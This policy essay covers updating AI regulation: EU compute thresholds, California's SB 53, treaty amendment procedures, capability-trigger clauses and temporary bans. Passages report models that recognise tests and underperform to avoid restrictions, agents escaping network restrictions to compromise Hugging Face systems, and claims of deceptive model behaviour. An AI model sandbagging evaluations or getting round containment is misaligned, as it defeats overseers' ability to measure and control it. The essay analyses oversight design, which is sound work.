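Post-training counts towards the EU's threshold, but it can add a lot of ability with comparatively few operations. Computing power that a model uses while answering doesn't count. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained the underlying model with about a third of the computing power in the EU's threshold, and that turning it into R1 added little to the total. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5, which was more capable than its earlier GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI estimates that it took less computing power to train. Several companies now let users choose how long a model works on an answer, so a model's performance can vary considerably while its training total stays the same.

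The Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But the Commission has to do this one model at a time, and if it does nothing, the model stays outside the rules. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects to relying on a single number at all and regards this as a departure from the Act's original approach of regulating AI by its use.

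### No date for changing the number

Article 51(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but it sets no date and lets the Commission judge when an update is necessary. Article 97 makes an update hard to block, but only after the Commission has adopted it.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, but work on systemic-risk criteria was among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although governments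 and experts had urged one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026, a few days before the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines.

In most cases so far, inaction has helped companies that wanted lighter rules, but here it mostly hurts them, because the old threshold brings more developers under the Act each year. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their firms. Some people who worry about severe risks wanted one too. Experts who had helped write the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice asked for a higher threshold and regular reviews of the code, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). A regulator with limited staff gains little from supervising dozens of ordinary models.

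*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's own research centre, had already suggested a way to avoid this drift. It proposed regular review periods for the threshold, with regulators and expert groups assessing it continuously.

### California's recommendations

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature a report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, recommending whether and how to update the law's definitions, including its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The definitions stay the same unless legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it.

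Under SB 53, the department can only recommend changes to the threshold, so the legislature must pass a bill to adopt them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, so even a recommendation that everyone accepted at once would normally take a year to bind anyone. The vetoed SB 1047 was stronger because a state agency would have set the threshold by regulation from 2027.

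SB 53 also steers the department towards simple definitions that developers can apply before they train a model and that outsiders can verify. These are good qualities in a rule, but they favour counting training operations over measuring what a finished model can do. The department may therefore recommend a new compute threshold with the same weaknesses.

### Ship safety before and after 1974

Under a rule called tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless enough parties object. Its best-known use is in ship safety. Amendments to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) instead took effect a year after two-thirds of the member governments had accepted them.

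In November 1965 the cruise ship *Yarmouth Castle* burned at sea and 90 people died. A year later governments adopted stricter fire-safety rules for older passenger ships. They adopted further amendments in 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. None of these amendments took effect under the 1960 convention.

The main problem was inaction rather than determined opposition. Each government had to take an amendment through its own legal procedures, where it was rarely urgent, and each new member raised the number of acceptances needed. In a treaty with 60 members, 21 governments could block a change by not acting on it.

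The 1974 version of SOLAS reversed the default for amending most of its technical rules. Once governments adopt an amendment, it counts as accepted after a set period, normally two years, which they can shorten to one. The amendment is blocked only if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after acceptance, except for governments that objected.

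| Change | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire safety on older passenger ships, under the 1960 rules | November 1966 | May 1980, as part of the 1974 convention | 13½ years |
| First amendments under the 1974 rules | November 1981 | September 1984 | 2 years 9 months |
| Monitoring of ferry doors, after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized | April 1988 | October 1989 | 18 months |
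| Security on ships and in ports, after the attacks of September 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | Under 19 months |

The two fastest changes followed disasters, which made governments hurry. The fire rules of 1966 also followed a disaster, but urgency wasn't enough to get them accepted. Tacit acceptance didn't take effect until May 1980, because governments first had to ratify the 1974 convention in the ordinary way. An AI treaty would also have to wait for ratification before its first automatic update, so negotiators would need to include tacit acceptance from the start.

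### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening the limits on a chemical already covered requires only an adjustment. The member countries try to agree on adjustments by consensus and can vote if that fails. An adjustment binds all of them six months after they receive formal notice.

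Several meetings adopted both kinds of change, which allows a fairly close comparison of the two procedures.

| Meeting | Adjustment took effect after | Amendment took effect after |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | 27 months |

The figures for amendments understate the difference, because they give the date when enough countries had ratified for the amendment to take effect, and other countries joined years later. Adding new chemicals may also have been more controversial than tightening limits on old ones, which would explain part of the gap.

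Adjustments made the protocol much stricter. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The London adjustment required a complete phase-out by 2000, and the Copenhagen adjustment moved the date to 1996. Expert panels had to reassess the science at least every four years, so new evidence reached a body that could act on it.

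AI is a harder case than CFCs. Governments could measure CFC production, and the few companies that made most CFCs were developing substitutes to sell. Officials could formally change an AI threshold just as quickly, but they know much less about whether the new number would protect anyone.

### Less democratic control

Tacit acceptance counts inaction as consent, and the main objection to it is that people can be bound by a change their elected representatives never discussed. The European Parliament has objected to only a small share of the EU's delegated acts since the procedure began in 2009. Members may have been content with the rest, or may not have read them. Under SOLAS, the tonnage rule gives extra weight to countries that register many ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, so with a few allies they could block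 an amendment that most countries want.

The United States couldn't copy the EU's procedure exactly. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can't let one of its chambers cancel an official's decision, because overriding the decision takes a new law. Congress could still let an agency change an AI threshold, but if the president supported the change, blocking it would normally take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. American legislators would therefore have less control than members of the European Parliament, which helps explain why the 2025 Senate bill on AI testing required Congress to approve any new definition.

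Some of this loss of control is acceptable if the power is narrow. Legislators can keep the basic duties in the law and let regulators update only numbers and technical lists. The AI Act mostly does this, since the Commission can move the threshold but can't remove the duties that apply above it.

### Capture of the updating body

Dickinson argues that well-organised industries tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and he expects regulators to depend on companies for knowledge of a fast-changing technology. Lobbyists can keep pressing a body that updates its rules every year, and technical updates attract fewer journalists than bills do.

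The Commission's consultation on the two lists suggests who would take part in a review. The 409 organisations that replied included 150 companies, 93 associations, 56 civil society groups and 7 universities. These figures don't show who persuaded the Commission, which rejected suggestions from many sides. But a review that relies on written submissions will receive most of them from people who are paid to write them.

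Dickinson also complains that slow rulemaking pushes agencies towards informal guidance, which is less transparent than a formal rule. A simple procedure for formal updates, with a published draft and a fixed period for objections, would reduce that problem.

### Updates that loosen

A procedure for updating rules quickly can also be used to weaken protection quickly. The law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also gave the Commission a delegated power to limit some duties for AI in products where other EU laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission must use this power by 2 August 2027, but its duty to update the threshold for the most capable models still has no deadline.

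The Parliament and Council required that the overall level of protection stay the same, and removing duplicate paperwork is a fair aim. But the Commission will judge what counts as equivalent, and anyone who disagrees must win a vote within a few months or go to court.

Legislators can write a rule that updates by default in one direction only. The US Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals if the Montreal Protocol's schedule became stricter, and where the two conflicted, the stricter one applied. If the protocol became looser, only Congress could relax the American rule. Congress did so in 1998 for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, using a large spending bill to delay its ban from 2001 to 2005 to match the protocol.

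A one-way rule would work for the list of high-risk uses, where adding a use quickly and removing one slowly does limited harm. It would work badly for the EU's computing threshold, because even some experts on severe risks want a higher number, and a rule that let the Commission lower it but not raise it would leave the AI Office supervising a growing number of ordinary models.

A default with a deadline would help more for the threshold. The Act could require the Commission to publish a new figure every August. If the Commission missed the date, the latest figure from the panel of scientists would apply unless the Parliament or the Council objected. If the Commission disliked the panel's figure, it would have to publish its own on time, with reasons. Companies would still lobby, and some of the lobbying would shift to the scientists, who would need conflict-of-interest rules at least as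 strict as those for officials.

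## Capability triggers and temporary rules that act first

A computing threshold, even one that officials update every August, measures only how much computation went into training a model, while legislators worry about what the model can do. A capability trigger starts a duty when AI systems reach a stated ability. Legislators agree on the duty in advance, so nobody has to win a vote when the ability appears and a company has a valuable product ready to sell. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount.

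Under a capability trigger, duties start only when there is evidence that a model has the specified capability. If nobody tests the models, or the tests find nothing, developers carry on as before. A good trigger therefore has to set out who does the testing and what happens if the results are late or disputed.

### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has ability X must have safeguards Y in place and must delay release or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on early versions of the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024).

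His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches the "tripwire" if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. The developer could release the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and would have to make theft by terrorists highly unlikely. A developer that couldn't do this shouldn't store the model.

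Capability triggers appeal to people who disagree about how close a dangerous ability is. Those who think it is close expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is far away expect to pay for little more than tests. Sunset clauses can win votes for a similar reason.

Testers can't check directly whether a model has reached the tripwire, since that would mean letting people build a weapon, so they use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. They assume that a model that fails these would also fail the real task. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model could do the real task, so Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with safeguards starting when a model gets near the tripwire. Companies have acted on this reasoning. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices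 make biological weapons. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) considered which other abilities should serve as tripwires.

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the leading developers with building more safety infrastructure than any law required. But these developers also choose the evaluation criteria and revise their commitments unilaterally. When one weakens its standards, the others face pressure to follow.

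Karnofsky expected this pressure and suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building more capable models. He thought regulation would be necessary in the long run. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the others to lower their requirements.

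*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should already have paused. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to stop if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have now done this or come close. The argument benefits from hindsight, since nobody signed that commitment, and a vague trigger like "deceptive behaviour" could have fired on a harmless laboratory demonstration. But the post fairly warns that people get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to write the trigger down early.

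### Triggers in statutes and bills

The EU's AI Act has the closest thing to a capability trigger now in force. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the Act's computing threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The definition follows the leading models, whether or not they are dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a similar definition, covering systems no more than a year behind the best. It acknowledges that a change in the speed of progress would change how many systems the definition covers, and that a specialised system could be dangerous despite poor general scores.

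An earlier version of California's SB 53 separately defined "dangerous capabilities" and let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), legislators removed both provisions to address opponents' concerns, folding the definition into "catastrophic risk". The final law requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, with thresholds they choose.

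The FRONTIER Act takes the same approach. Under the U.S. House text, large developers identify their own risk thresholds, assess their models against them and decide whether to release. They must review their framework every year but have to update it only if they think it appropriate. They must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball would also require a framework to include criteria for pausing training or release, so developers would at least have to say in advance when they would stop.

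These proposals also have to become law before a crisis. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A capability trigger removes the need for a later vote, but opponents can still prevent the vote to enact it.

### A model clause

The clause below concerns hacking, because a program can check whether an attack on a test network succeeded.

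> 1. A large developer must give each new model to the public testing laboratory at least 30 days before releasing it.
> 2. The laboratory gives the model 20 attempts to take control of a protected test network without human help. A model that succeeds at least twice has the stated ability.
> 3. The regulator certifies the result within those 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the model counts as having the ability until the regulator decides.
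> 4. A developer may offer a model with the ability only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and must protect the model from theft to a published standard.
> 5. Paragraph 4 applies to each model from the day it counts as having the ability or from 1 January 2029, whichever comes first. After that date, the regulator may exempt a model only if a new test shows that it lacks the ability.
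> 6. An appeal does not suspend paragraph 4.

The laboratory measures whether a model has the ability, and the regulator certifies the result. Before 2029, a model is restricted only if someone shows that it has the ability. Paragraph 5 sets a back-stop date, so from 2029 a model is restricted unless a new test finds that it lacks the ability.

Paragraph 2 includes a buffer for bad luck in testing. Suppose legislators are worried about models that succeed in one attempt out of five, or four in 20 on average. Such models will often succeed fewer than four times by chance, so a rule requiring four successes would miss many of them. The table uses the binomial distribution, the standard formula for the probability of a given number of successes in independent attempts.

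| Successes needed out of 20 | Chance of missing a model that succeeds 20% of the time | Chance of restricting a model that succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 26% |

Requiring only two successes unnecessarily restricts about a quarter of the weaker models. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error, but they take time and money.

Suppose in March 2027 a model succeeds three times. The developer objects that in two of the attempts it used a password the testers had accidentally left in a file, so only one success should count. The laboratory replies that real attackers look for stray passwords too. Both arguments are reasonable, and the regulator sides with the laboratory.

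The developer appeals. If an appeal suspended the restriction, the developer could sell freely until the appeal ended, and would have reason to prolong it by calling more expert witnesses. Paragraph 6 keeps the restriction in force during the appeal, so the developer loses customers and will probably ask for a quick retest on a corrected network. If the model then fails all 20 attempts, the restriction ends, and the developer has lost a few weeks of sales because of the laboratory's mistake.

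The opposite dispute is harder to settle. Suppose the regulator certifies in April 2027 that a model lacks the ability, and that summer a university team shows that it succeeds often when given better instructions. The clause gives the team no way to reopen the decision, and the developer has no reason to reopen it. The error can last up to 21 months, until the back-stop date requires a fresh test. Legislators could shorten this by letting outsiders request a retest, though competitors would use that right too.

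Opponents could still lobby to postpone the back-stop date, as companies did with the EU's high-risk rules, but they would need a new law.

### Tests that miss an ability

Karnofsky notes that a model may fail a test for a capability and then show it when someone prompts the model differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Testers therefore need skill and time to find out what a model can do. The clause also needs a rule for retesting, because a model that fails in March could succeed in June with a new tool.

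Some dangers have no agreed test that a law could use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on measurements that don't exist. There are no agreed methods for evaluating AI that improves itself or escapes control, and the methods for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are still unsettled. The framework leaves a federal centre to develop these methods later with the companies it will measure. The institute's main worry, like ARI's about the FRONTIER Act, is that state laws could lose their force years before the federal rules work.

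Models that recognise tests are a more basic problem, because their dangerous abilities could go undetected before release, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A capability trigger doesn't restrict a model that does badly in a test, so a model that deliberately performed below its ability would avoid the restrictions. Failing a test is becoming weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, although passing is strong evidence that it has one.

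One remedy is to disguise the tests. The 2025 Senate bill on AI testing called for blind evaluations where feasible, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Another remedy is to let real incidents trigger the rules. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main example of slow recognition. Engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

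The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress that month, would let the government order a shutdown after certain incidents. However, it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so an identical escape apparently wouldn't count, as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out. The exclusion is sensible because developers would run fewer tests if a bad result could lead to a shutdown. But it could still protect testing if it covered only events that stay inside the test environment.

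### Who controls the evidence and the timetable

Developers decide which version of a model to hand over, know which tools improve it and keep the logs. A public laboratory reduces this advantage but can't be sure it received the strongest version. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing an independent team inside each leading developer, with an employee's access and the power to stop a short list of actions, such as releasing a model whose abilities exceed a stated level. All the developers would pay into a common fund for these teams, so no developer could cut off its own team's funding.

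Even so, they caution that a trigger only moves discretion to the people who define, measure and verify it. Verifiers can also be slow, so opponents of a rule can shift their efforts from the legislature to the certifying body.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. This duty would start a year after the Commerce Department first licenses an organisation with capacity to do the work, or 90 days after a developer reaches the size threshold, "whichever is later". If the department never licenses anyone, the duty never starts. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but would face no penalty for taking longer. A simpler yearly audit of whether developers follow their own frameworks would begin a year after enactment, even if no organisation had been licensed.

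Replacing "later" with "earlier" wouldn't be enough, since it could require companies to hire assessors who don't exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* suggests that the government do the checking itself at first and hand it over gradually if a private market developed. Late licences would then mean more work for the government, but developers would still be bound by the duty.

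### Time to build and time to check

Knowing how long checking takes would help. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two times for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it decided beforehand.

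Suppose a company has a new AI generation ready every four months, and one team needs six months to check each. The team finishes checking the first generation six months after it is ready, the second eight months after and the third ten months after, by which time two newer generations are ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues call unresolved findings carried from one generation to the next "review debt". They want each developer to say in advance what reviewers must complete before the next step, and to treat checking that takes longer than building as a warning that reviews are falling behind. They don't claim that control is lost at that point, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

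The numbers would also be useful to legislators. A 30-day limit like the one in the model clause makes little sense if competent reviews take 90 days, and if checking time rose suddenly, legislators would have reason to ask whether the testers were short of staff or the developer was slow to give them access.

Developers could manipulate both times by starting the building clock late or narrowing the review. The proposal therefore has an independent supervisor run the clocks and keep the raw logs. Until one exists, developers would run the clocks themselves and publish their definitions. One company can take this first step without a law or its rivals' agreement, but the early numbers will be hard to trust or compare.

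### Banning new drugs first

A capability trigger takes effect only after a measurement. When harm may arrive before officials finish measuring it, drug law lets them ban a substance first and examine it afterwards.

In 1979 a slightly altered version of the opioid fentanyl appeared on the streets of California. It was legal because drug laws listed substances by name. Officials banned it in 1981, but chemists could change another part of the molecule and sell a new legal drug. The ordinary procedure for a ban required a scientific and medical evaluation, so bans lagged behind new drugs.

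In 1984 the US Congress let the attorney general put a substance temporarily in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". Officials must give 30 days' notice and consider three factors about abuse and risk instead of the usual eight. A temporary ban now lasts two years and can be extended by one. If no one acts, the drug stays banned for that period and then the ban lapses, so the officials who wanted it must finish the full evaluation in time to keep it.

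Until February 2018, the US government banned fentanyl variants one at a time. That month it issued a temporary order covering every substance related to fentanyl through certain chemical changes, so a new variant of that kind was illegal as soon as it was made. The order was due to end in February 2020, but Congress extended it at least nine times, mostly in spending bills, until the HALT Fentanyl Act made the class-wide ban permanent in July 2025.

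Britain created temporary class drug orders in 2011, after the stimulant mephedrone spread before ministers could ban it. The home secretary can ban the supply of a substance for up to 12 months while expert advisers examine it, and Parliament must approve the order soon after it starts. Possessing the drug for personal use isn't a crime during that time. The first order, on the ketamine-like drug methoxetamine, began in April 2012, and a permanent ban followed in February 2013. A 2015 order on a group of stimulants needed a second year because the advisers wanted more evidence. In 2016 Parliament banned the supply of almost any psychoactive substance that the law didn't exempt.

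### Effects and costs of the drug bans

The US class-wide ban seems to have discouraged new variants. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that forensic laboratories' reports of the covered substances fell by about 90% between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. The US ban may not explain the whole decline, because China banned the same class in May 2019 and traffickers were already turning to ordinary fentanyl.

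The order achieved its narrow purpose of stopping chemists from making legal versions of fentanyl, but US deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to more than 70,000 in 2021. Some suppliers moved to the nitazenes, a different family of opioids that spread after 2018. These fell outside the fentanyl definition, so officials had to go back to banning them individually.

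The ban mainly hindered research. Scientists who study a Schedule I drug need a special registration, secure storage and approval of their research plan. The class covered thousands of possible substances, nearly all untested. Some could have been harmless, and chemicals of this kind might even help treat overdoses. The 2025 law simplified registration, but researchers had worked under the stricter rules for seven years. Officials had tested only a small share of the class when the ban became permanent, so the promised examination was far from complete.

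### What carries over to AI

Few existing laws let anyone stop an AI system quickly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists who can halt what under current law. Utah's AI law and twelve states' chatbot laws give no one the power to stop a system. California's 2024 law on labelling AI content requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the labels.

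The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work somewhat like temporary drug bans. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

| Temporary rule | How long it lasts | What extends it |
|---|---|---|
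| US temporary drug ban | Two years | One extra year while officials pursue a permanent ban |
| British temporary drug order | 12 months | A new order or a permanent ban |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | 45 days | A final order, with a written finding |
| FRONTIER Act final order | 90 days | A fresh finding of imminent risk |

The AI orders are much shorter because a mistake would do more harm. Suspending a popular model would disrupt its customers within hours, whereas banning an untested street drug harms few legitimate businesses. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow smaller steps before a complete shutdown, such as slowing a model or limiting access, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Officials are more likely to act early if they have these milder options.

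The FRONTIER Act would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out improvised measures for this purpose, like the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026.

The fentanyl order also shows the advantage of covering a class. The European Commission has to classify models below its computing threshold one at a time, much as American officials once listed drugs, and a developer can release a slightly different model faster than officials can classify it. A rule covering every model with a specified ability would avoid this, but testers may argue for months about what a model can do, whereas a chemist can tell within hours whether a molecule fits the definition. An AI class therefore also needs features that are easier to check, such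 as being a modified version of a model already under an order.

A temporary ban also works less well on AI than on drugs once copies of a model are public. When drug production stops, supply shrinks because police seize shipments and users consume what they buy. Nobody can recall published weights, so an order issued after publication can do little.

A temporary AI order would also be harder to renew than the fentanyl order. Congress extended the fentanyl order easily, despite objections about long sentences and research, because drug traffickers have no lobbyists and few members wanted to vote for letting fentanyl variants become legal. AI companies would fight every renewal of an order against them. The fentanyl order's history therefore gives little reason to expect a temporary AI rule to become permanent by accident, and officials would have to gather their evidence within an AI order's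 45 or 90 days.

People trying to find out whether a model is dangerous need access to it. An order that suspends all development and internal use could also stop their work, much as placing fentanyl variants in Schedule I slowed research on them. An AI law could avoid this by exempting government testers and approved outside researchers from the start.
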